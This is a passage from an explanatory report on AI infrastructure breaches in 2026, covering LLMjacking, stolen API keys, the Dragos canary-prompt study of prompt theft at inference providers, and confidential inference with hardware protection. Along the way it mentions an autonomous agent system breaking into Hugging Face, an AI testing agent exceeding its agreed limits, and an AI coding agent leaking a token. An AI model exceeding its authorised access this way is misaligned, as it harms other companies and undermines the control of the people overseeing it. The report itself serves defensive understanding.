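| Railway | 20 | An intruder who gained extra rights in its build system |
| Warp | 23 | An outside vendor; signs of an "agent swarm" |
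| CommandCode | 28 | An attempt at distillation |
| Northflank | 30 | None in Wiz's account |

Distillation means training one model on a great many of another's answers. By 3 November, Wiz had added Chainstack, Trigger.dev and Nvidia's Brev. Allam (2026) confirmed in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker had accessed environment variables belonging to some of Trigger.dev's customer organisations. Zeabur published a full account of its incident and announced that it would close as a result.

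Such platforms attract thieves because they run other companies' programs and store the keys those programs need. If a platform has 5,000 customers with ten keys each, one break-in can yield 50,000 keys to thousands of other services. Attackers had used this route before October. In April, Vercel, which hosts web applications, disclosed a breach that had begun at Context.ai, an outside AI tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026).

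The companies confirmed the intrusions, and several named a cause. According to Wiz, the public accounts describe attackers searching for environment variables, particularly those that give access to AI models. Wiz found no single flaw or shared supplier behind the attacks.

Wiz goes further, calling the October incidents a series of attacks run by AI agents. Three companies reported signs of an "agent swarm", meaning many AI agents working together, but at the end of October most had not released technical details that outsiders could check. Such an attack is possible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system carried out the July break-in there from start to finish and reached several of the platform's service credentials. Speed alone does not prove that agents were involved in October, because an ordinary script can also test thousands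 of stolen keys in minutes. Logs of an intruder adapting to unexpected obstacles at several platforms at once would be better evidence.

A common motive is more plausible, though also unproven. Fireworks blamed criminals who sell model access, while OpenCode and CommandCode blamed distillation. Both explanations can be true, since a company that wants millions of answers cheaply could buy them from a seller of stolen access. Wiz says distillation drives some of the demand for stolen access. But some thieves took whatever they found. Wiz cites an allegation on social media that someone used keys stored at Railway to steal about $371,000 in cryptocurrency. The incidents could therefore be one campaign or the work of separate groups that noticed the same profitable targets.

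### How thieves sell access to models

Security researchers call the theft of model access LLMjacking. The thief puts a company's stolen API key into a gateway and charges buyers to send prompts through it. The model provider answers the prompts and bills the company.

Before selling a stolen key, thieves need to find out what it gives them access to. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) examines software that criminals use to test keys to Amazon's cloud. The software identifies the account behind each key, tests whether the key can call a language model in several regions, and saves the keys that work.

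Wiz followed two stolen company keys. It attributes their theft to one of the October breaches because the breached vendor's machines had previously used both heavily. The first unauthorised call came within 30 minutes of the reported theft. It requested Claude Fable 5.1 and failed, but a request for Claude Opus 5.5 then succeeded. For the next few days, each key was used for only 14 to 120 calls a day, and the calls with one key came about a minute apart from those with the other. Wiz concludes that a single program was checking whether the keys still worked.

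Four days after the first test, someone used dozens of internet addresses to try one of the keys on models from many companies. The bulk traffic began a few hours later. The thief made about 800,000 calls over the next thirty hours, an average of more than seven a second, before the key's owner or the provider stopped it. About 90% of the calls succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Claude Opus models.

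Wiz did not publish the bill, but if the average successful call had cost ten cents, 720,000 calls would have cost $72,000. Google's security researchers, quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), saw larger losses, with fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and as much as $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

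The owner of the key loses money first, but the thief may also be able to copy confidential data if the key opens stored files or request logs. Buyers also take a risk, because whoever runs the gateway can read and keep every prompt. A bargain reseller with an ordinary-looking website may work this way without telling its customers. Researchers can test what resellers do with prompts by planting canaries, which are unique fake secrets that nobody should use.

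### Keys that do less for a thief

An operator can give each vendor a separate key that permits only what the vendor's work requires. In Wiz's case, the key's policy allowed calls through a system that spreads requests across regions, so the provider slowed down only about 6% of them. A key restricted to one model in one region would have reached its limit much sooner, and a spending cap would have reduced the loss further. A cap can also interrupt a legitimate service on a busy day, so engineers usually set it high and add an alert at a lower level.

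Narrow permissions help less when the data they give access to contains other keys. Cursor's key could only read one folder, so the attacker could not change anything there, but the credentials inside the traces opened other systems. An operator therefore has to search data for secrets before sharing it. Cursor has since extended this scanning to its code and other internal data.

Keys that expire quickly leave a thief less time. If the key in Wiz's case had lasted an hour, the test in the first 30 minutes might have worked, but the flood four days later could not have happened. Many companies use keys without an expiry date and seldom replace them. The security firm GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets it had discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). Owners hesitate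 to revoke a key when they do not know which programs depend on it, as the article's title suggests. Short-lived keys force them to automate replacement from the start. However, a fault in the system that issues the keys can then stop every program at once. An intruder who remains inside the vendor can also collect each new key as it arrives.

The operator can also configure the key to work only from the vendor's internet addresses, which makes a stolen copy useless on a thief's own computer. Such a rule would have blocked the calls in Wiz's case, which came from home internet connections and rented servers. Cursor expanded these restrictions across its service providers after the October attack. The rule does not help if the attacker works from inside the vendor's network, as on Fireworks' development machines. It is also hard to apply when a vendor's addresses change often or when many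 unrelated customers of a cloud host share them.

These measures protect best in combination, because each one fails in different circumstances. A thief would need to use the key from the right network, within its short lifetime, and only for tasks the vendor is already allowed to do.

### Sending a vendor less

Keys can restrict a vendor to the data it should reach, but an attacker who controls the vendor can reach that data too. To reduce the damage, the operator has to send the vendor less data. The first set of stolen files that Fireworks reported to Notion contained only synthetic test data, so its theft harmed no users. Synthetic data suits many tests, but it can miss the odd spellings, mixed languages and unusual documents that cause real faults.

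Deleting shared data on a schedule also helps. Most of Cursor's exposed traces were from 2025, and Cursor had kept them for later analysis. If it had deleted each trace after, say, 90 days, the attacker would have found far fewer in October 2026. Researchers would also have had less data for comparing models over time, so a company may reasonably keep some older records. It can move them out of the vendor's reach and restore access only for a particular study.

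Removing names protects people less than deleting the text. Because Notion's transcripts are unlabelled, a thief cannot easily search them by company, but can still search them for passwords.

### Noticing theft and cutting off a vendor

Since stolen credentials produce valid logins, the operator has to look for unusual behaviour. If a vendor normally reads 200 licence records an hour from three known machines, an alert can go off when its account reads 20,000 or connects from a new address. These thresholds need regular adjustment, because if they are too low, large legitimate jobs trigger so many alerts that staff start to ignore them.

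After a theft, a company can cut off a vendor faster if it has prepared. Uber cut its data connections on the day Fireworks notified it, and Notion did so overnight. To respond this quickly, a company needs a current list of every key it has given the vendor, every key the vendor has given it, and every product that will stop working when the connection is cut. It can test the list by switching the vendor off for an hour at a quiet time. The first test will probably break something that isn't on the list, but this is much easier to repair during a test than after a theft.

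*Customer and Partner actions* (2026), by Acquia, a web hosting company that had its own incident in November, gives customers unusually specific instructions for replacing keys. Customers should permanently delete old credentials instead of just disabling them, issue new ones, and check each provider's access logs from the time the suspicious activity began. A company that doesn't check the logs may revoke a stolen key but miss an account that the thief created with it.

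Cutting off a vendor prevents further copying but cannot undo earlier copying. Notion deleted its data at Fireworks 11 days after the attacker entered the development machines. Cutting off a vendor is also difficult if the product depends on the vendor's models. Cursor moved all its inference traffic away from Fireworks, which requires another provider with enough spare capacity. A company with a standby provider can switch quickly, but sending the standby some of its live traffic lets one more company read its customers' prompts. It can instead test the standby with synthetic requests and send real ones only when it needs to switch.

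## How a provider's security is tested

Uber and Notion learned about the weaknesses at Fireworks only after thieves had exploited them. Customers can judge a provider earlier from scans of its internet addresses, auditors' reports and several other kinds of evidence, though each covers only part of the system. In 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos hid fake secrets in prompts and waited to see whether anyone used them, a test that customers can copy.

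### Mapping the systems that strangers can reach

To map a provider's systems, a tester lists its internet addresses and checks which ones respond to an outsider. Wiz found DeepSeek's open database this way. In November 2026, the security firm Claroc found that anyone could open more than 35,000 apps on Grok Build, an AI coding tool, without signing in, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026).

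Testers can do mapping without the provider's help, and an operator can repeat it every night. A positive result is hard to dispute because other people can open the same page, but a clean result covers only the addresses the tester knew about. Cloud storage like 302.ai's often has an address under the cloud company's domain, so a search for the operator's name may miss it. Mapping also cannot reveal a missing ownership check behind a login, or a thief who logs in with a valid key.

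Outsiders can measure some of a service's behaviour too, as Gu and colleagues did when they used response times to detect shared caches.

### Code review and penetration tests

In a code review, specialists read a program's code for errors. They can find flaws that rarely show from outside, such as a function that fetches a record without checking its owner. But they usually read only the provider's own code. Reviewers at OpenAI in early 2023 would probably have seen nothing wrong with the company's requests to Redis, because the error was in the redis-py library.

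In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to try to break into its systems under agreed rules. The test can show how small mistakes combine, as Wiz's test of Hugging Face did, but it covers only one version of the system for a limited time. If a provider changes its software daily and hires testers for two weeks a year, then for the other 50 weeks it runs versions the testers have never seen. Repairs also need testing, as SAP learned when Wiz bypassed its first fix within two weeks.

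The agreed rules also normally limit testers to the provider's own systems, because a provider cannot give permission for an attack on its cloud host or analytics firm. A test of OpenAI's servers, for example, would not have examined those of Mixpanel, the analytics firm it used. Customers who receive a test report should therefore first check which systems the testers were allowed to attack.

### Rewards for reported flaws

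Many companies pay outsiders who report flaws, a practice known as a bug bounty. OpenAI started its programme in April 2023 and in March 2025 raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. Its original rules covered the website, API and related systems but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic accepts reports of security flaws through the platform HackerOne. In May 2025 it also offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many forbidden topics, but searching for jailbreaks does not test whether its databases are safe.

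A reward programme brings in people with different skills year-round, and the company pays only for results. The number of reports is a poor measure of the company's security, since a low number could mean few flaws or few people looking. Thieves may also offer more for a flaw than the company does, since a day of stolen model access can cost the victim as much as OpenAI's top reward. The programme still gives honest researchers a legal way to report what they find.

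Honest researchers generally may not copy customers' data or use one flaw to explore further, so they often can't establish how much a criminal could have taken. Wiz kept within these limits when it examined DeepSeek's database.

### Searches by AI models

Language models can now do part of this work. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. In April, Anthropic reported that the more capable Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. People had examined both programs closely for decades, so younger software such as serving engines probably contains many flaws that a model could find.

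Models can search far more code than a human team, but someone still has to check the results. The developers of curl, an open-source program for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. A report is easier to check if it includes a working demonstration of the flaw that the developers can run.

Attackers can search open-source engines with the same kinds of models, so a discovery protects users only if the developers fix the flaw and operators install the fix. Searching code also does not reveal that an operator forgot to set a password or that a vendor lost a key. An AI agent can look for such weaknesses on a live system, but it may exceed the agreed limits, as happened in the July break-in at Hugging Face. A provider that runs such tests needs to block the agents' access to other companies'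 systems at the network level instead of relying on instructions.

### What a certificate covers

Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. SOC 2 is an American standard under which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls, such as removing employees' access when they leave. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security risks. Its certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

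These audits are good at detecting neglected routines. A company without a list of its vendors, or without anyone responsible for installing updates, will have difficulty passing. But auditors mostly check samples and documents, and they don't try to break in. If staff forget to revoke access in 1% of departures and the auditor examines 25 departures, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%.

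The company also chooses which systems the audit covers. If it includes only the service that customers use, the auditor won't look at research machines like the ones attackers entered at Fireworks. LiteLLM's website displayed both certifications at the time of the March 2026 attack, according to TechCrunch. Certification is still useful, but it is better evidence that a company has reasonable procedures than that attackers can't get in today.

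### Checking the provider's own logs

A provider can examine records that outsiders don't see, such as which account read a storage folder and from which machine. This works best when staff know what to look for. After the Redis bug, OpenAI could search for messages that had reached the wrong user because it already understood what had gone wrong.

A search without such a lead is harder, especially if the thief used valid credentials. A thief who copies requests before they reach the logging software may leave no trace in the logs. An intruder with administrator rights can delete records, so providers often send copies to a separate system where servers can add records but not change or delete them.

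Records are also limited by how long the provider keeps them. If a theft starts in mid-July and the provider learns of it in mid-November, records kept for 90 days no longer cover the first month. Access records do not need to include prompts, so a provider can keep them for a year without keeping conversations that long.

When a provider reports that it found no evidence of theft, customers need to know which records it searched and how far back those records went. Fireworks had to revise such a finding after a month.

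### Two million planted secrets

HD Moore, who created the widely used penetration testing tool Metasploit, is chief research officer at Dragos, which mainly protects industrial control systems. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each with its own canaries. Moore published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

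Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, lists several types, and KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* adds internet host names:

| Canary | What someone who reads the prompt might do | What the researchers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Key to an empty Amazon cloud account | Try the key | The commands and the address they came from |
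| Password for a server | Try to log in | The login attempt |
| Web link | Open the link | The time, the address and often the type of device |
| Host name | Look up the name | A query to the researchers' name server |
| Reference to a private code repository | Try to download the code | A request from the download program |

The Amazon keys worked, but the accounts contained nothing to steal. Dragos put each secret into a single prompt and sent that prompt once. If someone later used a secret, the researchers could look up the prompt that had contained it, along with that prompt's model, route and privacy setting.

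A single alarm may not show which company on the route leaked the prompt. Suppose a tester sends 100 canary keys to a provider through an aggregator and 100 directly. If thieves use keys from both batches, the leak is probably at the provider or something behind it. If they use only keys sent through the aggregator, the aggregator or a hidden intermediary becomes a more likely source.

The Dragos team also traced the routes that requests took. It put the address of an image on its own server into requests, so every system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. The team also traced routes by sending slightly faulty requests, because each router wrapped its own error message around the one it had received from the next machine. The team followed about 2,000 routes and found systems it could not identify on several hundred of them.

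### Three providers that did not know

Attackers were stealing data from at least three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft began in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest, in which attackers took a couple of hundred Amazon keys. Dragos had sent each key once, all to the same provider, during a few short periods in late October, and the attackers copied every request Dragos sent in those periods.

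Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. An attacker who could read a log of incoming requests might have obtained the same keys. In either case, the copying may have happened before the provider's software applied any retention setting.

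At the other two providers, the stolen prompts included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention (ZDR). Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. The theft does not by itself show that these two providers broke their promise not to retain the prompts, because ZDR does not protect a prompt during processing.

The thieves tried some keys within hours. They listed storage folders, searched for more passwords, tried to switch on language models and tried to create their own users so they could return later. They sent tens of thousands of commands to Amazon's cloud. Dragos planted one key on 21 October. Someone first used it the next day and was still using it three weeks later.

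Dragos believes that one attacker had broken into two of the providers, because a single rented server used keys almost immediately after they were sent to both. On 1 November the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing tool, but only to check that keys it already had still worked. This use does not show that AI carried out the break-ins.

The planted prompts contained nothing of value, but the providers processed them alongside real ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied customers' requests as well. This inference is reasonable because an attacker who takes every test request in a given period has no obvious way to leave out customers' requests.

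### Readers who did not need to break in

Sellers on one marketplace for model access could read prompts without attacking anyone. The marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, so some sellers offered low prices, turned on request logging and collected the prompts they received. Several appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand, then tried several of the planted Amazon keys from the same computer.

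Dragos had sent one of those keys through another router, which forwarded part of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. A seller on the marketplace could therefore have read prompts from customers who had avoided it. The router's operator later told Dragos that it had stopped forwarding traffic there.

Dragos also found that the systems of a Chinese AI company, which it did not name at first, had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. They opened about two thirds of the links in requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR. They also opened links in prompts sent through American providers that resold access to the company's models.

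Opening a planted link is weaker evidence of theft than trying a planted key, because a security scanner may open links to look for malicious websites and a search service may open them for indexing. One large American provider was still visiting a planted link more than two months after Dragos had included it in a single request to the provider's search service. Even if those visits were routine, the link must have been stored somewhere in the meantime, which is a risk because a private link can be enough to open a confidential document.

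### OpenRouter's response

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers from its service. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's offering of one model, and notified customers who might be affected. Dragos had not found a breach of OpenRouter itself. Some of the 125 endpoints lost their status only as a precaution, so the figure does not show how many violated their ZDR commitments.

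Neither company named the three providers or said whether those that OpenRouter removed were the ones Dragos had found breached. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarises three notices that other companies published:

| Provider | Its account of what happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together | An AI coding agent published an access token by mistake, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts and search them for credentials | Requests to three models, mostly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July |
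| Phala | An attacker took over an inference server that was running without its full protections and could read requests during processing | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service, where third parties may have read or stored them | Period not given |

The dates at Together and Phala are close to those of the earliest and largest thefts that Dragos describes, but no company has confirmed a connection. Together has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts. Had it done so earlier, fewer stored samples would have been available to the thief.

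OpenRouter's earlier checks relied largely on what providers told it. According to its documentation, OpenRouter works with providers to establish each endpoint's policy, and if the policy is unclear, it assumes the endpoint retains prompts. It does not count prompts held temporarily in a memory cache as retained. The ZDR label was based on a provider's policy, and OpenRouter had no routine way to test whether the provider followed it. The company now plans to run its own version of the canary tests continuously, check where providers forward requests, and require validation before an endpoint regains ZDR status.

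Continuous tests will help only if providers can't recognise them. A provider that knows which account belongs to the tester could handle that account's requests more carefully than everyone else's, so the test prompts have to resemble ordinary ones and come from different accounts over time.

Customers can also limit their own exposure. By default, OpenRouter allows providers that may store data, but customers can exclude them or require zero data retention (ZDR) for each request. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), Dragos advises customers to choose the underlying providers themselves and check that a privacy setting changes where their requests go.

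### MiniMax's explanation

The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, identifies the Chinese company as MiniMax. OpenRouter had already emailed customers to warn that third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax's models. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that someone opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them.

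In an explanation published on 24 November, MiniMax said its security monitoring system had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of the links. Some of these requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax wrote that it had recorded only links and internet addresses, and that it had found no other sign of prompts or answers reaching third parties in the requests it checked. It switched the system off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the saved links.

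This would explain most of the automatic visits. It also amounts to an admission that MiniMax stored part of the content of ZDR requests, whatever its reason. Two other observations are harder to explain.

Someone posted one secret link from the prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had access to a stored copy of the link. Dragos concluded that the full prompt had been stored, but this is not certain, because staff investigating Dragos's report could have found the link in a security log that contained complete links but not the rest of the prompt.

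A program on another company's cloud also tried to download the private code repositories that Dragos had mentioned in its prompts, but only when the prompts went to MiniMax's models. The attempts began after the automatic visits to links stopped on 22 October. A log of links might have included the repository addresses, but a scanner for dangerous websites would have little reason to copy the code. MiniMax did not comment on these attempts or on the Feishu chat.

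MiniMax deleted the saved links, which protected customers whose links still worked but also removed evidence that an independent investigator could have used. Atlas Cloud, an American company that resold MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

### How many canaries a test needs

Suppose a thief reads a share *r* of a provider's traffic and tries a share *u* of the keys found there. A single canary triggers an alarm with probability *ru* and stays silent with probability 1 − *ru*. If the canaries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* triggers an alarm is

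1 − (1 − *ru*)ⁿ

If a thief reads one request in 1,000 and tries one key in ten, *ru* is 0.0001. A test with 1,000 canaries then has about a 10% chance of detecting the theft, and one with 50,000 has about a 99% chance. A 95% chance requires about 3/*ru* canaries, which is 30,000 here. At one dollar per million tokens, 50,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $50, not counting the cost of the answers or of creating and monitoring the keys.

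The assumption that canaries are independent can fail when thefts happen in short bursts. Suppose a thief copies all of a provider's traffic for ten minutes during one week, which is again about one request in 1,000. If the tester spreads 50,000 canaries evenly over the week, about 50 fall within those ten minutes. If the thief tries one key in ten, the chance of an alarm is over 99%. If the tester instead sends all 50,000 within one randomly chosen hour, that hour has only about a 0.7% chance of overlapping with the theft. The formula gives 99% in both cases, but when canaries are sent close together, the thief tends to copy either many of them or none.

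The late October theft was of this kind. The couple of hundred stolen keys make up about 0.01% of Dragos's two million prompts. At that rate, a similar test with 1,000 prompts would have lost 0.1 prompts on average, so its chance of losing even one would have been at most 10%. A thief who controls one server may read all of its traffic but none of the traffic on the server next to it, so testers should spread canaries over different times, models, routes and privacy settings.

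A test that triggers no alarms limits only the product *ru*, where *r* is the share of traffic a thief reads and *u* is the chance that the thief tries a key found there. If 50,000 independent canaries trigger no alarm, a tester can be 95% confident that *ru* is below about 0.00006. If the thief would try one key in ten, that limit means the thief reads less than about 0.06% of traffic. If the thief would try only one in 1,000, the thief could be reading up to about 6%.

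And *u* may be zero, because someone who steals prompts to train a model or learn a company's plans has no need to try the keys in them. A careful thief may also avoid keys that look planted, or wait until the test is over. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) add in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* that canaries which rely on a call back to their owner fail when the reader is offline or when a service removes the active content. A thief who opens a planted link on a disconnected computer therefore sets off no alarm.

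An alarm is thus much more informative than silence. If someone uses a key that was planted in only one prompt, they almost certainly got it from that prompt, unless the tester leaked the list of keys. Customers can run a small version of this test by planting a few canaries in their own requests and treating any use of one as a break-in, though so few would mainly detect large thefts.

### Findings from companies that sell security

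Much of the evidence about the security of AI infrastructure comes from companies that sell protection for it, including Wiz, Oligo and Dragos. They have the skills and computers to do this research, but they also benefit when customers worry. A company is more likely to publish a search that found an exposed database than one that found nothing, so its reports give little idea of how many providers are secure.

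Readers can still check some claims. Operators can test whether a published software flaw exists, and a provider that closes a database after a report in effect confirms that it was open. OpenRouter acted on Dragos's findings, and several providers acknowledged incidents of their own. The main finding, that outsiders read prompts at several providers, therefore has support beyond Dragos. But only Dragos holds the records behind its more detailed conclusions, such as that one attacker entered two providers.

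Dragos did not name the three breached providers or report how many prompts each service received. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate what share of providers leaked or compare the providers fairly. Withholding the names gives the companies time to respond, but customers cannot tell which providers to avoid.

### What laws and commitments require

The EU's GDPR applies to the widest range of providers, regardless of the size of their models. It requires security measures appropriate to the risk, including regular tests of whether those measures work. A company that processes personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay, so the customer can meet its own deadline for notifying the authorities.

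Newer AI laws mostly concern companies that develop the largest models:

| Rule | Main duties on security, audits or incidents | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must protect the models and their physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
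| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Law in force from 2027, audits from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state rules. The rules' definitions focus on severe harm. In California, for example, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury. Theft of customers' prompts would normally fall under data protection or breach notification laws instead, if the prompts contain personal data that those laws cover.

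Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. None of the providers that published notices after the Dragos study is among the six. A company that only runs other developers' open models may also fall outside the new state laws, even if it handles prompts from thousands of businesses.

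## Hardware-protected inference and what it can prove

Canary tests can catch a provider that leaks prompts, but finding no leak doesn't prove that the provider is keeping its promises. Confidential inference is designed to let customers check those promises. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area, as NEAR AI does in its confidential mode. Before sending a prompt, the customer's device checks which software is running in the TEE.

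Ordinary encryption does not protect a prompt while it is being processed, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. The provider can therefore read it. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a second risk, that a cloud company renting out the machines can read it too. A trusted execution environment (TEE) should prevent both companies from reading the prompt.

### What the hardware does

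Most current designs use a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, so the hypervisor can read only ciphertext. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU has a matching mode that locks its debugging connections.

A customer cannot tell remotely whether a server encrypts its memory, so the hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement about the software it is running. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software. Any change to the measured software changes the hash. The processor signs the measurement with a key unique to the chip, and the manufacturer's certificates prove that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

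### One request, step by step

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that summarises messages and suggests wording without making the messages available to Meta. Suppose Ana asks it to summarise a chat with her landlord:

1. Ana's app asks for a connection and includes a new random number. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides her internet address from Meta.
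2. Software inside a TEE creates a private key and a matching public key. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the firmware version, and that also covers the random number and the public key.
3. The app checks AMD's signature, the firmware version and the random number. It also checks that the software appears in a log kept by Cloudflare and that Meta has not revoked it. If a check fails, the app does not send the chat.
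4. The app and the TEE agree on a session key, and the app encrypts the chat with it. Meta's routing machines forward the ciphertext.
5. The TEE decrypts the chat and sends it over another encrypted connection to a second TEE, which runs the model. That TEE checked its GPU's attestation when it started.
6. The text passes to the GPU through an encrypted channel. The GPU computes the summary, which returns to Ana in encrypted form.

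The report in step 2 covers the public key and the random number to prevent two attacks. If it left out the key, an attacker could show Ana a genuine TEE's report alongside the attacker's own key, and her app would encrypt the chat for the attacker. If it left out the random number, an attacker who had once broken into a TEE could replay its old report indefinitely.

The relay makes it harder to single out one person. If an attacker controls one of 1,000 machines and the system assigns requests without access to the senders' identities, the attacker sees about 0.1% of all requests and cannot choose whose. If the system had access to those identities, an insider could send all of one person's requests to that machine.

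The text is still readable in several places:

| Place | Is Ana's text readable there? |
|---|---|
| Ana's phone | Yes, to the app and to anyone who controls the phone |
| Relay, network and routing machines | No, though the size and timing of the traffic may be visible |
| The server's main memory | No, except to software inside the TEE |
| Connection between processor and GPU | No |
| Memory of an H100 | Yes, but the GPU blocks access from outside |
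| Direct links between several H100s | Yes, to someone who could tap them |
| Web search | The search query leaves the TEE as plain text |

Meta considers the links between GPUs hard to tap because they are fast and no commercial tapping equipment exists. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the data sent over these links.

### What an outsider can verify

An attestation gives Ana's app a hash of the software, but the hash doesn't show what the software does. To find out, someone has to obtain the program with that hash, confirm that it came from a particular version of the source code, and read that code. For the second step, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends reproducible builds, which produce an identical program for anyone who compiles the same source code. This stops a provider from publishing harmless code and running something else.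 The designs now in use differ mainly in how many of these steps they let outsiders take.

Apple went furthest when it introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that its devices cannot handle. According to the announcement quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build and record it in a tamper-proof log. Apple devices send data only to servers that can prove they run software in that log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out keeping personal data after the response, even for debugging.

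Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes its extension to Google's cloud, where it uses Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple records every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the fleet in a public-style ledger so that nobody can quietly add a machine. For components that could leak data if someone tampered with them, Apple requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent manufacturers. Apple phased in the protections during a summer preview, so the early service did not have all of them.

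WhatsApp's design is slightly less open. Meta makes its programs available to eligible researchers but keeps the model's weights and system prompts private. The log contains their hashes, so outsiders can check which versions a server is using but not what the system prompt tells the model to do. This matters when web search is on, because the model writes the queries that leave the TEE. Meta limits the model to five queries per prompt of up to 100 characters each, so at most 500 characters per prompt can leave this way. Users can see each query and turn search off.

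Google's Private AI Compute supports Pixel phone features such as transcript summaries (Google, *Private AI Compute*). Its models run on Google's own AI chips, and *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) describes the chips' protection as comparable to that of a typical TEE. Google publishes hashes of the programs, but the servers' attestations are checked against Google's internal reference values. Outside experts could not inspect that check in the first release, though Google planned to allow it later.

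Google instead relied more on a hired auditor. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, according to NCC Group (2025), but it excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps. The auditors found a timing side channel in the relay that could reveal users' identities under certain conditions. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users creates noise.

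Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research rather than a product. Most of the serving software stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often. A small loader program decrypts the prompt, passes it to the AI chip and encrypts the answer. The loader accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed and a secure build system has signed. The prompt is also readable on the API server, which turns it into tokens. Where the chips lack full protection, Anthropic relies on its cloud hosts for physical security and a trustworthy hypervisor.

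The design also protects Anthropic's model weights, which the loader releases only to the AI chip. Customers benefit less unless someone outside Anthropic can check the attestation. Anthropic is exploring independent key servers, which would release decryption keys only to software that other parties had approved. In October 2026 it brought in more expertise from Opaque Systems, a confidential computing company. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, calls this an acquisition, while 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, says the team is joining Anthropic as Opaque winds down.

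Commercial services are at different stages:

| Service | State in late 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Alpha test with a few customers since 25 November, no published price | OpenAI promises verifiable controls |
| Cohere's Model Vault | On sale, with separate machines for each customer | Cohere plans to publish its serving software for auditors |
| NEAR AI and Phala | On sale | Open-source code and attestation records |

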